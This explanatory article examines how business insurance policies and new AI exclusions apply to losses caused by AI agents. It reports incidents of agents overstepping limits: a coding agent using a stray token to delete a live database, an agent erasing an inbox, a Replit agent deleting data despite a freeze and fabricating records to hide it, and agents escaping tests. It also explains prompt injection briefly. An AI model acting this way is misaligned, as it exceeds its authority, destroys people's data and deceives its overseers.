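# Insurance for AI agent errors: new cover and new exclusions

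## Business insurance and the problem AI agents pose

Insurance for AI agent errors pays when an AI system acting for a business makes a costly mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal in several steps and takes actions through software, with little or no human approval. Businesses use agents to answer customers, place orders, issue refunds and change records. When an agent makes a mistake, the business may owe money to others or lose its own money, and it will normally turn first to its existing policies. Few of those policies mention AI. Insurers are now changing their policies to address it, but they disagree about how.

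Some insurers were starting to cover AI errors while others were withdrawing cover, the news agency AFP reported in March 2026 in *Who covers AI business blunders?*, published by The Star. Those offering cover included Armilla, a specialist that sells liability policies for AI errors, and Munich Re, a German insurance group whose products include guarantees of how well an AI model performs. Jonathan Mitchell of the brokerage Founder Shield told AFP that some standard policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion", which removes cover for nearly any claim connected with the use or development of AI. A specimen of this exclusion that Hopkins (2026) showed to London underwriters in *AI and Policy Wordings* applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not only by the policyholder.

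Michael von Gablenz, who heads AI insurance at Munich Re, told AFP that no technical fix can fully remove the risk of a model making errors, because AI systems are statistical models, which always carry uncertainty. This gives insurers a reason to offer new cover, since customers may pay to pass on a risk that engineers cannot remove. It also gives them a reason to add exclusions, since they may already be carrying that risk under old policies without having charged for it. Von Gablenz thinks the market for AI cover could outgrow cyber insurance, and the Deloitte Center for Financial Services projects premiums of as much as $4.8 billion by 2032. However, there is little claims history to support either forecast, and von Gablenz's company sells this insurance.

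### The policies a business already holds

Insurers divide a company's losses among several policies, each with its own trigger, the kind of event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. If a visitor to a software firm's office trips over a cable and is injured, the firm claims on its commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the standard US business policy for injury to others, damage to their property, and certain harms such as defamation. If the firm's billing program miscalculates and a client loses money, the firm needs an errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers clients' financial losses from faulty professional or technology services. London underwriters usually call the professional version professional indemnity. If a hacker copies the customer database, the firm claims on its cyber policy, which covers losses from hacking, data breaches and system failures, as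 the policy defines them. If a fraudster poses as the chief executive and persuades a clerk to wire money, the loss falls under crime insurance. If shareholders sue the board over any of these events, the directors claim on their directors and officers (D&O) policy.

Some of these are third-party losses, meaning harm to others for which the policyholder is liable, and others are first-party losses, meaning harm to the policyholder's own business. CGL and E&O policies deal with third-party losses, and crime policies deal mostly with first-party losses. Cyber policies commonly have sections for both. A single agent can cause both kinds of loss, for example by quoting a customer the wrong price and ordering ten times too much stock.

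Lior and Madhok (2025), in *Insuring the AI age*, matched twelve common types of insurance policy to AI losses and found that all had limitations. For instance, if an AI system gives bad advice and the client loses only money, neither the CGL policy nor a product liability policy will pay, so a business without E&O cover bears the loss. The insurer Chubb, in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, tells buyers to check whether an AI error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services".

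Two numbers set the size of any payment. The limit is the most an insurer will pay, and the retention is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears. In 2017 the drug company Merck had property cover with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, a common form of retention, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck would therefore have paid the first $150 million of an insured loss and its insurers up to $1.75 billion after that. (The same policies return below, because they became the best-known test of cover for a computer attack.)

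Insurers usually deal with a new risk by attaching an endorsement, a document that adds, removes or clarifies cover, rather than rewriting the whole policy. The law firm Fenwick notes that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced an endorsement in January 2026 that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability (CGL) policies. A business that renews the same policy with the same insurer can therefore lose cover through an added page or two.

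### Who carries the risk, and who checks the wording

The company that sells a policy may not be the one that pays the claims. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies while other insurers carry the risk. MGAs are common at Lloyd's of London, which is a market rather than a single insurer. Investors put capital into syndicates, and a managing agent runs each syndicate. In *Coverholders*, Lloyd's defines a coverholder as a company that a managing agent has authorised to enter into insurance contracts on a syndicate's behalf, and treats "managing general agent" as another name for it. The coverholder's contract with the managing agent may also let it collect premiums and issue policy documents, according to IRMI's *coverholder* entry.

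Insurers in turn buy reinsurance to pass on part of their own risk. This chain lets a small firm that knows how to test AI models offer cover without much capital of its own, as long as the syndicates and reinsurers behind it are willing. The reinsurers' worries therefore also shape what the small firm can sell.

US insurers are further divided into admitted and surplus-lines insurers. An admitted insurer holds a state's certificate of authority and must follow its rules on prices and policy wording. A surplus-lines, or nonadmitted, insurer takes risks that admitted insurers decline. The *State Licensing Handbook* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, states that surplus-lines insurers' rates and policy forms are generally unregulated. In most states, a broker must search the admitted market before turning to a surplus-lines insurer, and the most common standard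 is three refusals.

New products tend to start in surplus lines because they have no loss history. Actuaries struggle to price them by the usual methods, and insurers need freedom to change the price and the wording as claims come in. The NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025) puts US surplus-lines premiums at $131 billion in 2024, about 12% of all property and casualty premiums, with Lloyd's syndicates writing 16% of the surplus-lines total. Surplus-lines policyholders give up the protection of state guaranty funds, which pay at least some claims when an admitted insurer fails.

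The division also affects what outsiders can find out. Admitted insurers that add an AI exclusion generally have to file the form with a state, and some of those filings are public. Sellers of new AI cover mostly publish product pages and press releases, not full policy wordings. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They warn that their results measure what insurers publicly claim to cover, which may differ from what they would pay on a given claim.

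### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Software has caused business losses for decades, and lending and hiring systems have used AI models for years, but agents also have the authority to act. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, distinguishes information risk, which arises when a system produces a wrong answer or recommendation, from action risk, which arises when a system carries out decisions that directly cause a loss. The distinction comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose account of AI agents centers on whether a system can make lasting changes outside itself. For example, a chatbot that misstates an invoice total creates information risk, while an agent that pays the invoice creates action risk.

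Zhu ranks AI systems in five levels, which the invoice example can illustrate. An assistant can only draft a message about the invoice. A copilot with access to tools retrieves the invoice and prepares the payment for a person to approve. An autonomous digital agent makes the payment itself. In a multi-agent system, one agent might check the invoice, another pay it and a third update the accounts, each relying on the previous agent's output. At the top level, cyber-physical agents control robots, vehicles, buildings or industrial plant, so an error can injure someone. The same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build their own products, can be used at any level. Zhu concludes that insurers have to ask what a system may do without approval, and to which accounts and records, because they learn little from asking only whether a company uses AI.

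The ladder leaves out some dangerous software. Older automation that follows fixed scripts can send money to the wrong place, but many definitions don't count it as AI. A model that scores job applicants is AI, but it isn't an agent unless it rejects them by itself. The line between answers and actions is also less clear than it looks, because in business a statement is often an action too. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer about fares, though the chatbot had changed no records. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, imagines an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends the wrong claimant a legally binding settlement offer, which is both a piece of text and a transaction. Zhu's distinction works best as a guide to how fast and how far a mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

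Li, an actuary, argues that the basic law is not in serious dispute. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so courts attribute their actions to the people or companies that own them. But insurance policies commonly describe the people whose mistakes they cover, so a company can be fully responsible for its agent and still find that its policy was written with human staff in mind. Phil Dawson of Armilla told AFP about a commercial property company that wanted its insurance to treat an AI agent like any other member of staff and ended up with a special policy.

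Li also describes a small, real loss. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The deletion was immediate and irreversible. Afterwards it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, which an insurer investigating a claim would want to know.

Human approval would prevent some of these losses, and underwriters like to see it. Lior and Madhok explain that with a person in the loop, a failure probably looks like human error, which traditional insurance covers readily. Scholars they cite call that person a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame despite having little power to prevent the harm. But businesses buy agents largely to do without that person, as Dawson told AFP, so requiring human approval makes an agent easiest to insure but removes much of the reason for having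 it.

### Silent cover and the NotPetya precedent

By default, most AI losses fall under silent AI cover, which exists only because the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Affirmative AI cover expressly names AI errors or AI agent actions as insured causes of loss. Silent cover is bad for both parties because, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out, the policyholder may discover a gap only when it claims, and the insurer holds a risk it has never modelled.

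The phrase comes from "silent cyber", and cyber insurers learned its cost from a single piece of malware, NotPetya. In 2017 attackers broke into the software of a Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program. Foreign businesses in Ukraine used the program for tax filings, and the attackers sent out malicious code through its ordinary updates. On 27 June NotPetya began encrypting data on the machines it reached. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, and it spread to at least 64 countries.

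In 2019, Verisk estimated in *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* that insured losses from NotPetya exceeded $3 billion. Roughly 85% of that fell on property policies that had not expressly granted cyber cover, but two large losses made up more than 80% of the total. WannaCry, another 2017 attack, did an estimated $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. The cost of silent cover depends heavily on who is hit and what policies they hold.

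Merck's policies covered some losses from cyberattacks, though the story is often told as one of policies that never mentioned hacking. The policies defined physical damage to include the corruption of computer data and programs, and one clause covered certain interruptions caused by a malicious act against the company's systems. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and their consultant attributed NotPetya, with high confidence, to actors working for Russia. That exclusion did not mention cyberattacks.

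The outcome then depended largely on the burden of proof. In New Jersey, a policyholder must first show that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, noting that insurers knew cyberattacks had become common but had not changed the wording. The appeal court agreed in May 2023. McGuireWoods (2024) reported that the parties settled the dispute, over losses of about $1.4 billion, days before the state's supreme court was due to hear it. The case suggests that insurers that don't want to pay for AI errors should write an exclusion for them before a loss occurs.

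Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reports a distinction the broker Aon drew between two kinds of silent cover. Cover can be unintended, where the wording does not address the cause of loss and the parties end up arguing over it, or unpriced, where the insurer has implicitly accepted the risk and charged nothing for it. AI now raises both problems. When the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for the market's underwriting firms, surveyed its members in mid-2025, many found the questions hard to answer. Underwriters collect little information about customers' use of AI and often do not know whether a customer uses it at all, which leaves them unable to charge for the exposure.

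To deal with silent cyber, Lloyd's told underwriters in a July 2019 bulletin, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), that every policy must either grant cyber cover or exclude it. The rule took effect on 1 January 2020 for policies covering damage to the policyholder's own property. Liability insurance and reinsurance followed in later phases, the last in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022). Because insurers could choose either option, some policyholders got clearer policies but lost cyber cover.

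### Where AI resembles cyber, and where it does not

AI has so far followed the same sequence. Policies at first did not mention it, and then insurers introduced exclusions and specialist policies at roughly the same time. NotPetya was expensive because one accounting program carried the malware to many companies, and today a great many businesses similarly have products that rely on a few foundation models. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims under many policies at once.

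Some in the London insurance market think AI needs no separate treatment. The Lloyd's Market Association, in *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025), described AI as software and therefore "a subset of cyber risk". Its example is a program that controls the chemicals added to drinking water. If the program contaminates the supply because the operator was negligent, the operator is likely to be liable to the people harmed, and it makes no obvious difference whether the program used AI.

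The association's model cyber clauses define a "computer system" to include software, so in its view they already apply to AI. In *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* (2026), it ranked the clauses by how much AI risk they leave with the insurer, from complete cyber exclusions (least) to full grants of cover (most). It judged that cyber policies themselves probably give some cover for AI risks. If AI is software, a business whose liability policy has a complete cyber exclusion may have lost its cover for AI errors years ago, even though the exclusion does not mention AI.

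The drinking-water example is persuasive for a physical injury for which somebody is plainly liable, but it helps much less with an agent that grants a thousand refunds it should have refused. In that case, no attacker has entered the system, no data has leaked, and every server is running. The agent may be working as designed, since a statistical model that is right most of the time will sometimes be wrong. Lloyd's 2019 definition of cyber risk includes accidental acts and omissions, but the cyber policies that businesses buy usually pay out in fewer circumstances. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Old policies for new technology*, they typically require a security incident or a breach of personal data, and an erroneous output will not usually count as either. Some policies also pay when a system fails without an attack, but a system that keeps running and makes bad decisions may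 not count as having failed.

According to Leung and colleagues, silent cyber and AI also differ in the question a claims handler has to answer. With silent cyber, the handler usually asks whether a cyber event is part of another loss, such as a factory shutdown. With AI, the handler may have to decide whether the system caused the loss, was the tool somebody used to cause it, was itself the defective product, or merely happened to be there. Which policy applies depends on the answer. A legal citation invented by a model looks like professional negligence, a tampered document that misleads an agent looks like hacking, and a faked video of an executive looks like crime. A business that holds only one of the matching policies may not be covered if its insurer classifies the event differently.

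## How existing policies respond when an agent causes a loss

A liability policy pays for somebody else's loss only when the policyholder is legally responsible for it, though it usually also covers defence costs, even when the claim turns out to be weak. Someone therefore has to show that the business owes money for an agent's mistake before anyone argues over whether cyber or E&O cover applies.

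### Who is responsible for the agent

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot had told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, to buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the tribunal disagreed and found the airline responsible for the information on its website.

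Air Canada had to pay a little over C$800, including interest and fees. That is far below the retention an airline would normally carry, so its insurers would have paid nothing. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 5,000 passengers and the airline owes C$4 million. The airline bears the whole sum if the policy treats each passenger's claim as a separate loss, because every claim falls within the retention. If the policy combines related claims into one loss, the airline bears the retention once and the insurer pays the rest, up to the limit. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the clauses that govern this depend on words such as "event" and "related act", which courts have struggled with for years. They suggest that policies could state directly whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

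The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. But it fits the general rule Li describes, under which courts attribute an agent's conduct to the company behind it.

That still leaves the question of which company is responsible. A business that deploys an agent often buys it from a developer, which builds it on another company's foundation model. Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer, and the developer replies that the business configured the agent badly or gave it too much access.

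The contract between the developer and the business using the agent may settle in advance much of what the business can recover. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at roughly the past year's fees, and many disclaim lost profits and the accuracy of AI output. If a retailer pays $30,000 a year for a customer service agent that wrongly grants $600,000 of refunds, a one-year cap lets it recover at most $30,000 from the developer, even if the developer was entirely at fault. An insurer that pays the retailer's claim can usually take over its right to sue the developer, but the cap still applies. The cap does not normally bind people who never agreed to it, so if the retailer's customers are harmed, they may still be able to sue the developer directly.

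When the contract's wording is open to dispute, the parties need evidence of what caused the loss. According to Trout and colleagues, unless the business kept proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the foundation model or someone's configuration of it was responsible. A claims handler might have to run the same prompts on the unmodified model, inspect the agent's standing instructions, and check any data used to adapt the model. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify that work.

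### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

The next day, the founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token (a string of characters that works like a password for software), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The command took nine seconds to delete a storage volume, which also held the routine backups.

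The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published before knowing the outcome. Railway's own account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command, the token and the lack of any delay or undo on this route, whereas deletions through Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. But it adds that Railway later recovered the database in full, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane says so too. Some later commentary does not reflect the recovery, including Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually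 Pays?* (2026), which still describes the backups as lost. For an insurer, the recovery greatly reduces the claim, from three months of missing records to a short period of disruption, emergency work and angry customers.

The two first-hand accounts, each from a side with an obvious interest in its version, disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token only to manage web domains, and writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted, so each one can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much power. The case illustrates how customers and suppliers can dispute responsibility, since PocketOS left a powerful token in a file and Railway had issued it without a clear warning. Crane also blames Cursor,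 whose advertised guardrails did not stop the deletion, and has contacted lawyers.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text listing the safety rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Many reports dwelt on this "confession", but it is poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what led to the action. An insurer would therefore rely more on the logs.

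### The deletion under a CGL policy

Crane's post mentions lawyers but no insurance, so the analysis below applies common policy wording to the facts and does not describe a real claim. Wordings vary, and a single definition can change whether the loss is covered.

Cover under a CGL policy depends on the term "property damage", which the standard US form defines as physical injury to tangible property or the loss of its use. The form states that electronic data is not tangible property, whereas Merck's property policies did the opposite. The definition applies whether or not the agent had valid credentials. A CGL policy would not cover PocketOS's own costs because CGL insurance is for harm to others.

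The rental companies could argue instead that they lost the use of their cars, which are tangible property, because some may have stood idle when nobody knew who had booked them. However, the standard form also excludes damages arising from the loss of electronic data, which probably defeats this argument.

CGL cover is more useful when an agent's mistake injures someone or damages a reputation. Rosanes reports that Wolf River Electric, a US solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements that it says appeared in Google's AI search summaries. An ordinary business whose agent published something similar about a competitor might claim under the defamation part of its CGL policy, unless the insurer had added one of the AI exclusions discussed in the next section.

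### The deletion under a cyber policy

Cyber policies are the hardest to apply. They commonly pay after a "security failure", which usually means the policyholder's defences failed to prevent malware, a denial-of-service attack or "unauthorized access". Infosecurity Magazine argues that this wording implies an intruder, so the policy may not pay when a company's own agent deletes records using valid credentials.

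An agent's use of a valid credential may still be unauthorised. PocketOS had given the agent a task in staging, and nobody had told it to use a token from an unrelated file or to touch the live database. If an employee had borrowed a colleague's password to do the same, PocketOS could reasonably say that the employee had exceeded their authority. Insurers already accept that insiders can cause security events. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, August 2026) gives unauthorised access by an employee who steals data as an example of what most policies are written for.

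The insurer would answer that PocketOS had installed the agent, that the token belonged to PocketOS, and that Railway's system had accepted the token and run the command, as it would have for any script. On this view, no defence failed because no defence against that command was in place. The insurer might add that the employee in the usual example is a thief, whereas nobody here meant any harm. Both readings are arguable, and the result would depend on whether the policy's definition of unauthorised access includes authorised users who exceed their permission.

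PocketOS would have a weaker case if it had given the agent the token on purpose. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, told Reuters that some losses from agents will "absolutely fall within cyber policies", but that cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data, with no hacker involved.

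A cyber policy that also covers "system failure" might also pay for the loss, since PocketOS's service did stop working properly. This cover usually starts after a waiting period of some hours and can pay for lost income and extra expense. Reuters notes that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim. PocketOS would still have to check whose systems the policy covers, because its database was on Railway's computers and many policies treat a supplier's outage separately, often with a lower limit.

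The rental companies might claim on their own cyber policies under contingent business interruption cover, which pays when a supplier's failure disrupts the policyholder's business. Trout and colleagues consider this probably the next most important cover for AI agents, after cover for a business's own losses and for its legal liability. The rental companies had not deployed an agent and may not have known that PocketOS used one.

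### The deletion under E&O and crime policies

Technology E&O cover is the best fit for the rental companies' claims against PocketOS. Cover depends on whether the claim arises from "professional services" or "technology services", and PocketOS was in the business of providing the software its clients lost the use of. It doesn't depend on whether the agent's access was authorised. A rental company would have to show that PocketOS performed its service badly and that this cost it money, and it could point to the token left in a file and the backups stored in the same place as the data. The same facts would bring PocketOS's own claim within the policy.

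E&O insurance covers claims by clients, so it would not normally repay PocketOS for its own costs, such as the time it spent rebuilding bookings. Li also raises the problem that the policy wording may cover only mistakes made by people. PocketOS could answer that its staff made the relevant choices when they set up the agent and stored the token.

E&O policies generally exclude deliberate or dishonest acts by the policyholder, and Trout and colleagues ask whether an agent's apparent deception would trigger these exclusions. They cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and generated about 4,000 fake records that covered up the deletion. They conclude that traditional policies do not adequately settle the question. The policyholder seems to have the better argument, since these exclusions exist to stop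 people insuring their own wrongdoing and no one at the business intended any, but the business would have to win that argument after the loss.

PocketOS is also fortunate to be a technology company. A car rental firm that ran its own booking agent might not be providing professional services, and might never have bought E&O cover. The same is true of shops, hotels and manufacturers, which are the kinds of businesses that buy customer service agents from vendors.

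Crime insurance covers theft and fraud. Nobody stole anything or tricked anybody at PocketOS, so a crime policy would pay nothing. Crime cover could become relevant when an agent handles money. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives at Arup, a British engineering firm, and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million (about $25 million). Rosanes expects an insurer and a policyholder in such a case to dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent, with crime, cyber and social-engineering cover (for payments that staff are tricked into making) all potentially relevant.

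Suppose a fraudster sends a false invoice to an agent that pays bills. Some crime policies require somebody to have deceived an "employee", and an agent is not one. If the agent instead pays the wrong supplier without any fraud, crime cover is probably irrelevant, though the two losses look much the same to the finance director.

Chubb warns that one AI event can trigger several policies at once. Each policy usually has its own retention. PocketOS could therefore bear two retentions for one command if it had to claim its interruption costs under a cyber policy and its clients' claims under an E&O policy.

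### Attacks that use AI, and agents that make mistakes

Reuters spoke to eight executives and to analysts, and reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language for more autonomous systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled tests and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but they raised the question of whether an AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker.

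Reuters reported that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing language applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. She called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". A Beazley spokesperson said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that Beazley is developing new cover as new risks emerge. These insurers have a market to protect, which Munich Re puts at nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025 and expects to reach roughly $28 billion by 2030.

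But Davis's condition leaves out mistakes that cause no conventional cyber incident. Reuters reports that some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event, and that executives in parts of the industry were discussing targeted exclusions for liability of this kind. (They were also discussing exclusions for a failure that hits many companies at once.)

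Most of the new endorsements to cyber policies deal with attacks. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition introduced one that widened the definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI, and extended its cover for fraudulent transfers to instructions delivered by deepfake. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers generally follow this pattern. Such wording would help a company in Arup's position but would do little for PocketOS, which would still have difficulty showing that a security failure happened.

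Beazley followed in September 2026 with what Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) calls a "clarifying endorsement", intended to reassure clients about how their existing cover treats AI-related cyberattacks. A clarification can help clients by removing an argument the insurer might otherwise make, but it does not necessarily extend the policy to any new kind of event.

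AXA XL's 2024 endorsement was for businesses building their own generative AI models. It added new cover for data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), infringement of usage rights in that data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Most buyers of agents do not build models, so the endorsement was not aimed at them.

CFC, a London-based specialist insurer, comes closer to covering an agent's own mistakes. Rosanes reports that it is adding affirmative AI wording to technology E&O and professional liability policies as well as to cyber policies. E&O cover does not require an intruder, so the main doubt is whether an AI system's error counts as the policyholder's. A sentence confirming that it does would remove that doubt. This would help only businesses that sell services to clients and buy this type of policy.

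Some losses are hard to class as either an attack or a mistake. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them. If a prompt injection had caused the PocketOS deletion, the company would have had a much stronger cyber claim because an attacker was involved, even though the command, the token and the damage would have been the same. Trout and colleagues note that the page carrying the hidden instructions may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. A business could then lose cyber cover for the loss because it cannot prove that its agent was attacked.

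Endorsements often set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one type of loss within the policy. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. It advises buyers to ask before renewing whether the policy still covers a loss caused by their own AI when nobody can find an attacker. According to *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026), the broker WTW said in October 2026 that policyholders were questioning their cover for generative AI losses.

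### The estimate that over 90% of exposure sits in older policies

Trout and colleagues argue that agents fit poorly in both cyber and technology E&O policies. Prompt injections trick agents much as phishing emails trick staff, but a company may replace the model behind all its agents in a single update, whereas it does not replace all its staff at once. Conventional business software is usually predictable and built for one purpose, while agents accept open-ended instructions. They write that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk still sat in silent cover within conventional policies.

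That number is widely cited, but Trout and colleagues did not calculate it. They cite a fact sheet from Aon and give no method or sample. They also do not specify whether the percentage measures policy limits, premiums or expected losses, which could give very different figures. They list 31 December 2025 as the date they consulted the fact sheet, which makes the March 2026 date hard to explain. Rosanes presents the figure as a finding of the report by Trout and colleagues, which makes it sound more like a measurement than it is.

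The direction is easy to believe. Few insurers sell policies that name AI errors, and those policies are small by the standards of corporate insurance, so most of whatever exposure insurers have must lie in older forms. Other evidence points the same way, without putting a number on it. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial warned that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses hide inside cyber, D&O and liability policies, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*. A survey by the broker Gallagher, which Regulation Tomorrow cites, found that one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. (Each of them may deal with many policyholders, so this does not mean that a fifth of businesses have had such a loss.)

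The 90% figure describes insurers' exposure rather than businesses' losses, so even if it is right, it does not mean that insurers would pay 90% of losses from agents. The PocketOS deletion, for example, could expose a cyber insurer to a claim, but the insurer might owe nothing because no security failure occurred. The figure also excludes losses that no policy would cover.

The report's authorship is another reason for caution about the 90% estimate. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Three of the other 36 authors also work there, and three work for Aon, the source of the estimate. The rest include employees of QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, academics, and policy researchers. According to a note in the report, authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim,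 so the long list of names lends the estimate less support than it may seem to.

Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think the warnings may be overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest in specialist AI cover. The report recommends that regulators push insurers to end silent cover by a set date, that insurers reward customers who meet a recognised standard for agents, and that the industry develop dedicated AI cover. These changes would probably bring AIUC business. According to Rosanes, the report acknowledges the criticism but says existing wording is already creating uncertainty for insurers and policyholders.

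The reply is correct that policy wording is uncertain. The executives who spoke to Reuters describe the same uncertainty, and several of them work for insurers that would rather keep AI risks inside their cyber policies than lose the business to a specialist. The report also includes findings that do not help AIUC's case. It estimates that AI incidents fell by roughly 80% relative to usage between 2023 and 2025, though it cautions that the data are noisy, and it calls today's specialist products expensive and often narrow. But its only support for the share of exposure that falls under uncertain wording is Aon's fact sheet.

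## What the AI exclusions say and how courts may read them

Silent cover ends when an insurer attaches an exclusion to the policy. US insurers have two main models to copy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, issued three optional forms for general liability insurance, available since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US insurance group, wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of directors. The ISO forms and Berkley's exclusion define AI differently, but the difference in which policies they amend matters more for a business whose agent makes a mistake.

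### The three ISO forms

A CGL policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes defamation and invasion of privacy. The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 prints the text of the ISO forms. Each form contains only a one- or two-sentence exclusion and a definition of generative AI.

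CG 40 47 removes cover under both parts of the policy for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 does this only under Coverage B, so a business whose insurer chooses it keeps its cover for bodily injury and property damage under Coverage A. CG 35 08 amends a separate ISO coverage part, not the CGL policy. That part covers products and completed operations, meaning harm caused by goods after they are sold or by work after it is finished. Standard CGL policies include such harm in Coverage A, where CG 40 47 applies. CG 35 08 therefore matters mainly to businesses that buy product liability cover separately.

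ISO published the AI forms together with new, much longer exclusions for assault and human trafficking. The assault exclusion applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" assault by anyone. It also excludes claims that the policyholder was negligent in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the person responsible. The AI exclusion does not mention negligent supervision. An insurer would argue that "arising out of" is wide enough to include a failure to supervise an AI system. A policyholder could answer that ISO's drafters excluded negligent supervision by name twice in the same set of forms, but not in this exclusion.

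### What counts as generative AI

ISO's definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples of content, but the list is not exhaustive. Verisk based this wording on definitions from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents.

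A payment script that follows fixed rules is outside the definition because it has not learned from data. A purely predictive model, such as one that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, is harder to place. Big "I" explains that ordinary AI processes data and makes decisions, whereas generative AI creates new content, and on that view a score is not content. But the forms also include "responses", which they do not define, and a score is arguably a response to an application. The policyholder has the better argument, because if every output were a response, the word "generative" would barely narrow the exclusion, but an insurer could still argue in good faith that a score is a response.

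This uncertainty affects one of the insurers' own examples. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates their worries with a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods on a production line before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. CG 40 47 may not apply if the system only sorts good units from bad ones, because it then creates no text, images or code.

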